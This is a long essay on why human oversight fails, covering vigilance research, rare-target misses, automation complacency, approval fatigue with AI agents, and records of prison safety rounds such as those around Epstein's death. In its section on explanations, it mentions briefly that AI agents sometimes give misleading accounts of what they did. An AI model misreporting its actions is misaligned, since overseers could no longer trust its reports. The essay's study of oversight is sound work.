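Some critics think that rules of this kind are misconceived, however much evidence they require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all wrongly assume people can do the oversight assigned to them. Experiments suggest that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and may defer to bad advice or override good advice.

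Green also argues that such policies can do harm. If a government agency wants to use a flawed algorithm, a rule requiring human oversight lets it go ahead while appearing to have dealt with the risk. When something goes wrong, the front-line official who approved the output tends to be blamed, rather than the agency that bought the system or the company that built it. *Humanwashing* repeats this warning. The British and Californian tests give businesses a related incentive to claim human involvement, because the claim can free them from other duties.

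The opposing view is that the rules fail because they accept poor evidence, and that lawmakers could change this. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), from a discussion on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, many hospitals could show that she overrode it, but far fewer could show what she saw, how much confidence the system reported, or whether she was still able to intervene. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and can't be recovered later unless they are recorded then. Mototsugu Shiraki proposed also recording what the clinician was trying to achieve and why she decided as she did.

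These are opinions in a forum thread, and Phiri and Shiraki are both promoting their own record formats. But Priem's point about timing is sound, and the Canaccord case supports it. The panel could rely on the surveillance platform's records because the platform logged Centeno's actions as he took them. He made up a year of reviews in the spreadsheet afterwards, and only the file's metadata revealed it.

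A reviewer who has to write a fuller record, with a reason for every decision, also has less time to read the next case and may start pasting in the same sentence. Remy Wehrung, another participant in the thread, expected organisations to hand much of this work to AI agents that capture the context of decisions and check whether oversight met the legal conditions. Shiraki answered that such agents can confirm that a step took place but cannot supply the reviewer's reasoning if nobody recorded it.

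How well better evidence answers Green's objection depends on why oversight fails. Centeno said he never understood what he was looking for in some of his reports. Requiring stricter records might have made him open those reports every day, but it would not have taught him to recognise a suspicious trade. Such a requirement can expose capable people who skip the work, and probably deters some of them. But if people cannot do the task even when they try, better records can make matters worse, because a complete file of careful but useless reviews is more reassuring than a signature alone.

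Green also proposes requiring evidence, but at an earlier stage. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirically that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it. This order seems right, because a record that reviewers read their cases is not worth much unless the agency has first shown that they can catch the errors that matter. Agencies would still need such records, because reviewers who performed well in a trial can stop reading once the system is in daily use.

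## Why people stop checking: automation complacency and rare events

Someone who reviews well in a trial can miss far more in daily work without being lazy or dishonest. Attention fades during long monitoring sessions, people miss rare targets more often than common ones, and they check a machine less when it has performed consistently. These causes often occur together, but a remedy for one can fail for another.

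### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrew watched radar screens for the faint marks of German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more marks they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, describes how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

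Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the Clock Test, a laboratory task Mackworth designed. Participants watched a six-inch pointer travel in a circle over a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it completely.

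In later experiments, at least half of the eventual decline in detection usually occurred in the first 15 minutes, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals per hour. In one, observers detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%, so even fresh observers missed many signals.

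More complicated tasks do not always make the decline worse. When one experimenter asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal onward. Other experimenters used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but their observers missed signals throughout. A steady detection rate therefore does not prove good monitoring, because the rate may have been low from the beginning.

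Psychologists disagree about what changes during a watch. Signal detection theory, which they have applied to the problem since the early 1960s, separates two reasons for missing a signal. An observer may have become worse at telling signals from other events, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or she may want more evidence before she reports one, which is a stricter criterion. A stricter criterion also reduces false alarms, so experimenters can estimate the two separately by counting both kinds of error:

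sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of signals the observer reports, F is the share of other events she reports by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher c means she is more reluctant to report anything.

In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, and the dispute continues. Jerison and Pickett suggested in the same year that observers might stop paying attention for part of the time. During those lapses they would report neither real signals nor false ones, which in the statistics looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

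A supervisor who counts a reviewer's missed cases cannot tell from the count whether the reviewer saw something doubtful and let it pass or was not paying attention. If the reviewer let doubtful cases pass, the supervisor could ask her to report them in future. If she was not paying attention, she probably needs a break or a shorter shift.

### Rare targets

In the Clock Test a signal is gone in a second, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. But people also miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, the observers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and decided much faster that a display contained no tool.

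One explanation is that people learn to give up the search sooner when there is usually nothing to find. Another is that they press "no" out of habit. When experimenters let observers correct their last answer, the observers could catch their own mistakes. If habit were the whole explanation, the effect might matter little in jobs where people report their findings more deliberately.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs in such a job. They added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100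 mammograms in a laboratory, where the share was 50%.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% in the laboratory. The fifteen cancers missed in the clinic were detectable. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), although that difference could have been due to chance.

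With these error rates, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, while the criterion (c) rises from about −0.3 to 0.2. The radiologists seem to have been more reluctant to call an image suspicious when cancer was rare, and perhaps also somewhat worse at telling images with cancer from those without. This calculation treats several readers as one, so the exact values don't mean much.

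The comparison also has a weakness that the researchers acknowledge. The radiologists knew they were in a study when they read the laboratory cases, so the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought they were looking at real patients. This seems right, but people may also concentrate better when they know someone is scoring them.

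People may miss targets more often as they become even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Many reviewers look for things at least this rare. For example, a prison officer may pass thousands of cells before reaching one where a prisoner is in danger.

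A more recent paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), attributes much of the rare-target effect to people's minds wandering when a search rarely finds anything. Its analysis suggests that people search more slowly while their minds wander. This makes reading time harder to interpret, because a reviewer who spends a long time on a case may be thinking about something else.

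### Reliable automation

In many jobs a machine does the first check and a person only has to catch what it misses. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied this with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored four gauges for malfunctions and corrected them. If the system missed one, the participant had to notice the drifting pointer and press a key within ten seconds.

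Each ten-minute block had sixteen malfunctions. For some participants, the system caught the same number in every block, either fourteen (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone had practised all three tasks by hand, and the groups had been similarly good at spotting malfunctions.

The participants whose system alternated soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions that it missed. Those with a constant system did much worse. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group improved but did not catch up.

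It made no significant difference whether the constant system caught fourteen malfunctions or nine. The researchers concluded that a machine's consistency, rather than its good performance, makes people complacent. They suggested that participants formed an early opinion of the system and stopped revising it. However, the subgroups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability.

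The word "complacency" also doesn't fully fit participants who neglected the gauges, because they were partly following instructions. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also said that the system was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch its failures. Many workplaces give similarly mixed instructions when they introduce automation to save time and then ask staff to keep checking it.

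Complacency depends partly on whether people have other tasks. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with the same kind of simulation and 40 participants. Participants again detected far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that a test in which reviewers have nothing else to do may overestimate how well they will monitor at work.

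In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants seemed to miss at least half of the lapses software made when it took over a task. The software ran one of the three tasks at a time and occasionally performed it slightly wrongly. Afterwards, participants reported noticing 50% of these lapses when the joystick task was automated, 40% for the gauges and 25% for the fuel. The researchers did not ask after every block because they did not want participants to start looking for lapses.

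### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias means following the system's recommendation over other evidence, even when the recommendation is wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish the two by the kind of error the system makes, with complacency showing when it fails to give advice and bias occurring when it gives incorrect advice.

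If a bank's software fails to flag a fraudulent payment, an analyst who no longer looks at unflagged payments will miss it. This is automation complacency. If the software wrongly flags an honest customer as a fraudster, and the analyst reads the customer's file, sees a good explanation for the payment and blocks the account anyway because of the flag, that is automation bias. An access log might reveal the complacency, because she never opened the first payment, but it wouldn't reveal the bias, because she opened the second file and read it.

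Automation complacency and automation bias overlap in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention is central to both. They found that automation bias leads people to overlook problems the machine hasn't flagged and to follow its bad advice. It also affects experts and teams, so assigning a more senior reviewer or adding a colleague doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

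In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists less than their colleagues, but still reduced their accuracy.

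### When checking less makes sense

A person can miss an error without being complacent, because checking takes time they could spend on other work. Suppose a clerk checks invoices that software has read. Each check costs £2 of her time and has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one, and a missed error costs £100. If p is the share of invoices the software gets wrong, a check saves £80 × p on average, which exceeds £2 only if p is above 2.5%. If the software misreads 1% of invoices, the company would lose money by having her check them all.

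But the clerk doesn't know p and has to estimate it from experience. After n correct invoices in a row, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. So after 120 correct invoices in a row, she could reasonably check fewer, as long as the software and the invoices stay the same. She would still need to check a sample to find out whether either had changed.

Severe errors are worth checking for even when they are very rare. If an undetected error cost £100,000, a check would be worthwhile at any error rate above one in 40,000. The clerk would need to see about 120,000 correct invoices before she could be confident that the rate was lower, and few people will ever see that many. But the software will feel reliable after a few hundred correct outputs, however much its errors would cost.

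Similar reasoning applies to the radiologists' reluctance to report cancer when it was rare. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, an ideal observer who expected targets in 1% of cases would report one only when the evidence was at least 99 times more likely with a target than without one. If half of the cases had targets, any evidence that favoured a target would be enough. Evans and colleagues accept that such caution is usually sensible, for example when someone thinks she has seen a flying saucer. It is dangerous in cancer screening because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second look.

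That explanation is harder to apply to the flight simulation. People who had to catch seven failures every ten minutes had much more reason to watch the gauges than people who had to catch two, yet they did not do significantly better. Participants with the alternating system may have behaved sensibly, since they had repeated evidence that its performance could change.

The person who decides how much to check may also not be the one harmed by a mistake. A loan officer who approves a wrong credit score without checking it saves three minutes, while the applicant loses the loan. Checking less can then be rational for the officer even though it is a failure of oversight, and more training would not change this incentive.

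Complacency follows a run of correct outputs, but a related problem occurs when most alarms are false. Hospital staff use the term alarm fatigue for the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. A bedside monitor may sound, for example, because an electrode has come loose or a patient has turned over.

If a nurse heard 200 alarms in a shift and spent two minutes on each, she would need more than six and a half hours, and she has other patients to look after. She therefore has to ignore or silence some alarms. Real emergencies are rare. If four of the 200 alarms need action, each one she skips has only a 2% chance of being one of them. Telling her to answer every alarm would not give her the time to do so.

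If the hospital eliminated half of the false alarms, by replacing worn electrodes or widening the limits that trigger an alarm, she would need less than three and a half hours, and nearly 4% of the alarms would be real. The hospital would have to check that the wider limits did not also eliminate any of the four real alarms. A log that records only how quickly she silences alarms would not show whether the change had helped, because silencing an alarm shows that she acknowledged it, not that she reviewed it.

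### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents often ask their users for permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on other people's research and does not measure how often users approve harmful actions, but there are good reasons to expect approval fatigue.

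A user supervising an agent is usually also trying to finish her own work, such as fixing a program. This resembles the flight simulation more than a test in which monitoring is the only task. Most requests are probably harmless, so dangerous ones are rare. Agents also produce plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them.

Experience with agents does not necessarily make people better supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work, but they miss departures from the plan and errors that the tests don't cover. Experts are particularly likely to rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their expertise, as when a programmer uses an agent to write in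 an unfamiliar language.

However, automatic approval is not always a lapse. A developer might let an agent read files without asking and save her attention for requests to delete them. She would approve a larger share of actions without looking, but could be supervising the agent better than a colleague who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day. To tell whether experience improves or weakens oversight, researchers would need to know what happened to the harmful requests, not just how many requests users approved.

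Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers who leave more of the work to agents get less practice at it, and so may become worse at recognising mistakes over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem in factories and aircraft an "irony of automation", because operators lose their skills even though their remaining job is to handle the hardest failures. If AI companies train models on user feedback, a careless approval could also teach the model that a bad action was acceptable.

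### Remedies

Rest is among the best-supported remedies for fading attention. Besides Mackworth's experiment with a half-hour break, *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Mackworth also found that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Feedback is harder to give in ordinary monitoring than in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when each signal appeared, because nobody may know that a reviewer has missed something.

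Warnings have a weaker record. In one version of the Clock Test, Mackworth told participants to be especially alert when a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, and this had no effect. In another, a telephone message after an hour encouraged participants to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Shalev describes the message as motivating, while *The vigilance decrement* counts the call as an interruption. Because the call was both, the experiment doesn't show whether the encouragement or the interruption helped. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that motivation and false feedback can each reduce misses of rare targets, although an employer would struggle to keep deceiving its reviewers for long.

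Training seems to help with some problems but not others. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, after which their performance stayed stable throughout the watch. Such practice probably works best when the signal always looks the same. A reviewer of loan decisions or AI agents has to recognise many kinds of error, including some that nobody has seen before.

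Kasneci and Kasneci cite several studies in which explanations did not reliably lead people to trust AI advice only when it deserved trust. One difficulty is that someone has to check the explanation too. A fluent but wrong explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, and AI agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

For rare targets, researchers have tried many changes to the search task itself. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, summarise the results:

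| Change to the task | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they can answer | Rare targets still missed more often |
| Showing people which areas they have not looked at | No more thorough search, and no reduction in the effect |
| Showing half of the items at a time | No reduction |
| Filming people while they search | Better detection overall, but the effect remained |
| Having two people search | Mixed results |
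| Asking which item looks most like the target | Effect disappeared, but people picked an item every time |
| Asking the same question, then whether the item is a target | Effect returned |
| Adding a burst of frequent targets with feedback | Effect reduced |

The failure of forced delay suggests that making reviewers wait before they can click "approve" may not make them check more carefully, because they can spend the wait thinking about something else. The wait may still prevent some accidental clicks. Filming is a partial remedy at best. People searched better on camera, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

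Another approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own, so reversing the order should reduce this influence. A radiologist, for example, would assess the image first, then compare her answer with the AI's and look again if they disagreed. But she would have to do the whole assessment herself, so the hospital would lose much of the time it wanted the AI to save. The method also can't help when the machine filters what people see, because an analyst can't judge a payment that never reaches her.

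Becker and colleagues tested the most promising entry in the table, frequent targets with feedback. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. For half of each student's session, they added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. Some students saw the extra displays in one burst, with a T in half of the displays. Others saw them scattered through the session, with a T in every one. Both versions improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. However, an earlier paper, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, reports that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms as well as detection.

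The students took slightly longer to decide that a display contained no target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that the extra targets drew people's eyes towards items with similar features. People did not inspect more items, although the slower responses had suggested a more thorough search. A further experiment indicated that the method works because targets seem more common, not because of the feedback alone.

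An employer that uses planted cases to measure its reviewers might therefore also improve their performance, but it would need a lot of them. In the scattered version, one display in every six was a test, and targets appeared in a quarter of all displays instead of a tenth. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Similarly, a bank that plants many examples of one kind of fraud may make its analysts better at finding that kind, but not much better at finding a kind they have never seen.

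## Checking that rounds were made: signed sheets, scanners and video

Prison officers and nurses on psychiatric wards often monitor people by walking past their rooms at set intervals and looking in. A clinic can read a refrigerator chart a day late, but an officer who misses a round can't go back and see what was happening in the cell at the time. Checking later whether the officer looked requires a record of the round, such as a signed sheet, an electronic scan or a video.

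These records would have differed greatly for one round in August 2019. The financier Jeffrey Epstein was awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges in the Special Housing Unit of the Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in New York. Prisoners in the unit spent about 23 hours a day locked in their cells, which were arranged in six rows of eight, called tiers. Officers had to observe every prisoner at least once in each half hour, at irregular times and no more than 40 minutes apart. A round of Epstein's tier was due between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m. on 10 August. Nobody made that round, and staff found him dead when they brought breakfast at about 6:30. The medical examiner concluded that he had killed himself.

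### Signed sheets

According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Custody, Care* (2023), an officer named Tova Noel filled in and initialled the round sheets, including the entries for the 2 a.m. round, at the start of the midnight shift, as she usually did. Each tier's sheet had 13 false entries, for a total of 78. Noel and the other staff member on duty, Michael Thomas, admitted that they had made none of these rounds. Prosecutors charged both with falsifying records, but the court dismissed the charges after both fulfilled deferred prosecution agreements.

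Staff in federal prisons normally guarded against this by keeping each sheet at the far end of its tier, so that an officer had to walk past every cell to initial it. That night all the sheets were at the officers' desk. Even when a sheet is kept at the far end, an officer can fill in several lines on one visit, but Noel would have had to walk down each tier at least once.

A lieutenant could also have caught the false entries. She visited the unit for about seven minutes at around 4 a.m., partly to sign the round sheets. If Noel had filled them in at midnight, they already listed rounds for the two and a half hours after the lieutenant's visit, and she only needed to compare them with a clock. She didn't walk down the tiers, and told investigators that her job was to speak with the officers on duty. Her training and several senior managers contradicted this, but no written policy defined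 what a lieutenant had to do on a round.

Officers also had to count the prisoners at set times and write the total on a slip. A total is more useful than a set of initials because it can be checked against the number of prisoners present. On the afternoon of 9 August a prisoner moved out of the unit, leaving 72, but nobody updated the jail's database until 12:35 a.m. The slips for 10 p.m. and midnight still showed 73. A real count would have exposed the error. An officer in the control centre knew that the 10 p.m. figure was wrong, but altered the slip and accepted it instead of asking for a recount.

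The 3 a.m. and 5 a.m. slips had the correct total of 72, although nobody had counted then either. By then the lieutenant had noticed the discrepancy and corrected the database, and Noel recalled that Thomas had spoken with someone and that they then changed the slips. So while a wrong total is strong evidence that nobody counted, a correct total is weak evidence of a count if staff could have learned the number from a colleague.

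The staff knew about the rounds, and a supervisor in the unit had hung a sign on a computer declaring rounds on Epstein mandatory "AS PER GOD!!!!" But Noel told investigators that she had never completed rounds every 30 minutes while working there, and that officers counted deliveries of food or supplies as rounds. A man who worked with her that evening, on his third consecutive eight-hour shift, said that nobody did the 10 p.m. count because everyone was tired.

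Investigators can examine an original signed sheet only if the prison has kept it. *Notification of Concerns Regarding Federal Bureau of Prisons' Policies* (Horowitz, 2024) describes a case in which a prisoner died after an assault and two officers had skipped several rounds and falsified the log. Staff photocopied the log, but the prison destroyed the original about 30 days later as a matter of routine, which complicated a possible prosecution. An original can preserve details that a copy loses, such as differences in ink that might indicate whether someone wrote a whole night's entries in one sitting.

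Horowitz, who was the Justice Department's inspector general, asked six federal prisons how long they kept such logs. Their answers ranged from 30 days to ten years. The official schedule required six months, but the policy documents staff used did not mention this requirement. Even six months may be too short, because investigators often discover false entries only while looking into something else. The Bureau of Prisons, which runs the federal prisons, blamed the problem mainly on individual misconduct but agreed to set baseline standards for the logs and to reconsider how long prisons keep them.

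### Scanners

A scanner system replaces the initials with an electronic record. The jail fixes barcodes or electronic tags to its walls, officers hold a portable reader to each one as they pass, and the system stores the location and time. If there had been a tag at the far end of Epstein's tier, Noel could not have recorded the 2 a.m. round at midnight. The missing scan would have been visible by 2:30, and a supervisor could have called the desk to ask about it.

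A scan records that a scanner was at a particular point at a particular time. It does not prove who was holding the scanner, and an officer who has a photograph of a barcode may be able to scan it without leaving the desk. Even a genuine scan shows only that somebody reached the tag, so an officer can scan a tag at the entrance to a tier and turn back without walking the tier.

Los Angeles County's jails use barcodes in this way. The law requires staff to check prisoners for signs of life every 15 to 60 minutes, depending on the type of housing. In *L.A. County jail deputies' safety checks decline when supervisors aren't watching*, Haley Broder, who chairs a commission that inspects the jails, told Henry that she sees deputies walk to the scanners without glancing into the cells. She said she has also watched deputies scan the barcode and move on when a prisoner had blocked the view with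 a sheet or towel.

In 2026, the county's inspector general reviewed camera footage of 171 checks that staff made in one dorm of Men's Central Jail between 18 and 31 October. The checks were on time, but only 2%, or about three, were of adequate quality. A supervisor who looked only at the scan times would have had little reason to worry. The average check took 39 seconds for 82 people, or about half a second each. On about 93% of the checks, staff did not enter the bathroom as required, even though an attacker had fatally injured a man in the dorm's showers two years earlier.

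None of the checks was staggered, so prisoners could easily predict when the next one would come. The sheriff's department could have seen this from the scan times without watching any video. Barcodes at both ends of the route would also have shown how quickly staff walked it. The inspector general recommended more barcodes, so that deputies would have to walk the whole route. This would probably have got them into the bathroom, but a deputy can hurry from one barcode to the next without looking at anybody.

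The duration of a check is hard to interpret without knowing the number of people and the layout. In two units at another jail, Twin Towers, checks averaged 38 and 39 seconds, almost the same as in the dorm, yet the reviewers rated about 90% of them in both units as adequate. If one of these units held 16 people in cells along a single walkway, 39 seconds would allow more than two seconds for each person. A minimum time that suited that unit would be far too short for a dorm with 82 people and a separate bathroom.

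The 90% rating may also be too high. The reviewers marked a deputy down at a cell only if he didn't move his head or looked away from the cell entirely, and they noted that staff often walked quickly and rarely slowed or stopped. A deputy could therefore pass a check by turning towards each cell, even if he hadn't seen whether the person inside was breathing.

### How staff behave when someone is watching

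The inspector general's staff also visited both jails with each jail's leaders in December and January. The deputies they watched performed "exemplary" checks. Deputies at Twin Towers took several seconds to look into each cell and used their flashlights to get a response from the person inside. The inspectors then watched footage from before and after the visits. In that footage, deputies at Twin Towers walked past the cells without pausing and finished their checks in less than a minute on average, while those at Men's Central skipped whole sections of the route.

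The deputies performed better during the visit than they normally did in the footage, so the inspector general concluded that they already understood the job and did not need more training, which the department had often prescribed after a death. This seems right. Green's objection that people often can't do the oversight assigned to them is weaker here, because looking into a cell is much easier than judging an algorithm's recommendation.

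A lack of time could still be part of the explanation. Looking at each of the dorm's 82 people for three seconds would take about four minutes. Hourly checks at that pace would take more than an hour and a half each day, compared with about 16 minutes at the pace in the footage. The department has said that it has too few staff. Broder disputes that explanation because she often finds deputies watching television or films during her inspections.

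The cameras also recorded on ordinary days, but they did not have the same effect as the visitors, probably because deputies did not expect anyone to watch the footage closely. Sergeants had to audit safety checks every day, but the department had not given them standard criteria. They approved checks in which staff had not walked the required route in the dorm at Men's Central or had not looked into every cell at Twin Towers. The daily audits therefore recorded these checks as adequate, although footage from the same cameras could have shown that they were not.

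The consequences for staff were usually mild. In July 2024, deputies failed to notice a dead man during 19 hours of poor checks, and rigor mortis had set in by the time they found him. Twenty deputies received reprimands. The state of the body was evidence against the earlier checks, whatever the scanner records contained, but such evidence is available only after someone has died.

The inspector general questioned the quality or timing of safety checks in about 40% of the 253 deaths in the county's jails from 2020 to 2025. The department responded that this does not mean poor checks caused or contributed to those deaths. That is fair, since even a careful check may come too late, and checks get more scrutiny after a death than on an ordinary night. But the findings about the dorm came from two weeks of routine checks, so the department's response does not address them.

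The department also said it had strengthened its training, electronic monitoring and audits, and had assigned sergeants specifically to safety checks. Since 2022 it had opened 31 administrative investigations and disciplined 81 staff members over safety checks, although it declined to say how severe the discipline was. In March 2026 the county's elected supervisors voted 4–0 for a motion that required closer monitoring of the cameras and better safety checks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County leaders push new safety measures inside jails* (2026). The department had not yet reported back on its work to improve the checks when Henry's article appeared.

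### Comparing the record with video

Video was the main evidence against the sheets in New York, although the unit had only one recording camera. It covered much of the common area and parts of the stairs, but not Epstein's cell door. The footage still disproved the 2 a.m. round, because an officer had to cross the common area to reach Epstein's tier. From about 1 a.m. to 3 a.m., it showed Noel and Thomas sitting at their desk without moving, apparently asleep. Nobody entered the tier between about 10:40 p.m. and 6:30 a.m.

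The same camera could not have proved that a round was adequate. At about 10:40 p.m. it recorded an officer, probably Noel, carrying linen or clothing up to Epstein's tier, but the footage doesn't show whether she looked into the cells. The video quality was also poor, so the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General had to combine the footage with interviews, prison records and a log of what the two had looked up on the unit's computers.

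A second camera, on Epstein's tier, was working but not recording. A disk had failed on 29 July, and about half of the jail's cameras had stopped recording. Their live pictures continued, and no one had the job of checking the recordings, so staff did not notice until 8 August. They had not finished the repair when Epstein died two days later. A prison that relies on video to verify its rounds also has to check regularly that it can play the video back.

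The table compares the records that an officer's behaviour at 2 a.m. would produce, assuming she always initials the sheet and all the equipment works.

| What the officer does | Signed sheet | Scanner at the end of the tier | Camera at the entrance | Camera on the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the desk | Initials | No scan | Nobody enters | Nobody appears |
| Walks to the tag without looking into the cells | Initials | Scan | Officer enters | Officer passes the doors |
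| Looks into every cell but misses a problem | Initials | Scan | Officer enters | Officer turns to each door |
| Looks into every cell and correctly sees no problem | Initials | Scan | Officer enters | Officer turns to each door |

None of these records shows whether an officer missed a problem or correctly saw that there was none, but video can sometimes reveal a failure to act. In Los Angeles, footage showed a man on the floor of a dorm, seemingly unable to get up, for about 22 hours. During one check, other prisoners appeared to wave for help. Staff walked over, seemed to speak to him briefly and left. The department judged the safety checks compliant with its policy.

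An earlier video review covered the Los Angeles Police Department, which runs its jails separately from the county's. In October 2015 the department's inspector general began examining checks at its busiest jail, where staff had to check each prisoner and cell every half hour. His office reviewed 264 hours of footage and assessed 198 checks. It also used the jail's paper logs (Associated Press, 2016). The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Los Angeles Police Department Metropolitan Detention Center* reports that 163 of the 198 checks (82.3%) failed to meet the required standards.

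A camera can easily detect most of these failures. Officers never entered the cell block in 137 of the checks, and in the other 26 they entered but did not inspect the whole floor, according to WitnessLA's *IG Review Reveals LAPD Officers' Cell Block Checks Violate Policy*. The review also found that jailers had sometimes miscounted the prisoners, which a scan could not have shown.

The 82.3% figure depends partly on the standard used. The reviewers tested each check against state regulations, the jail's manual and the department's "stated expectations". They recommended revising the policy to specifically require jailers to enter the cell blocks (Los Angeles Times, 2016), so some jailers may have believed they could do a proper check from outside. The president of the department's civilian oversight commission said the review had identified no problems with the treatment or care of prisoners.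 This is somewhat reassuring, but serious emergencies are rare, so a jail with poor checks can go a long time without one.

Watching 264 hours of footage at normal speed would take one person 33 eight-hour days, or 80 minutes for each check assessed. Reviewers can save most of this time if they already know when the checks took place, since the 171 checks in the county's dorm lasted less than two hours in total. To test whether a recorded round took place, a reviewer only has to watch the few minutes around the recorded time. To find the longest period without a check, she also has to go through the footage between rounds, although she can speed it up.

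A prison that only wants to know whether it has a serious problem can watch video of a small random sample of checks. If 82% of checks were flawed, as at the police jail, a random sample of five would almost certainly include a flawed one. The Bureau of Prisons told Fortune (2023) that it would review video to ensure that officers were making their rounds in restrictive housing, where prisoners spend most of the day in their cells. Reviewers need a clear definition of an adequate round, which the sergeants in Los Angeles did not have.

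### Psychiatric observation and proximity sensors

Psychiatric staff watch some patients continuously and check others at intervals, such as every 15 minutes. Continuous observation should be easier to verify, because any period without an observer breaks the rule. Epstein's jail placed him on suicide watch after an apparent suicide attempt on 23 July, and then under less restrictive psychological observation until 30 July. The jail's log for 23 July showed that he left the suicide-watch room for more than six hours to see his lawyers. During the following week he met them for eight to eleven hours a day without direct observation.

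The jail's policy allowed such visits only in rare cases, with approval from senior managers. The inspector general found no evidence that they had approved his. Staff had kept a log that showed the departure from the rule, which they had not done on the night he died.

When patients must be checked at intervals, a ward can use the same kind of initialled sheet as a prison, but a nurse can fill it in at the start of a shift, as Noel did. Some hospitals use proximity sensors instead. The patient wears a wristband with a small radio transmitter, and the nurse's tablet accepts an entry only when the wristband is nearby. This is better than a barcode on the wall because the nurse has to find the patient, who may have moved to another room.

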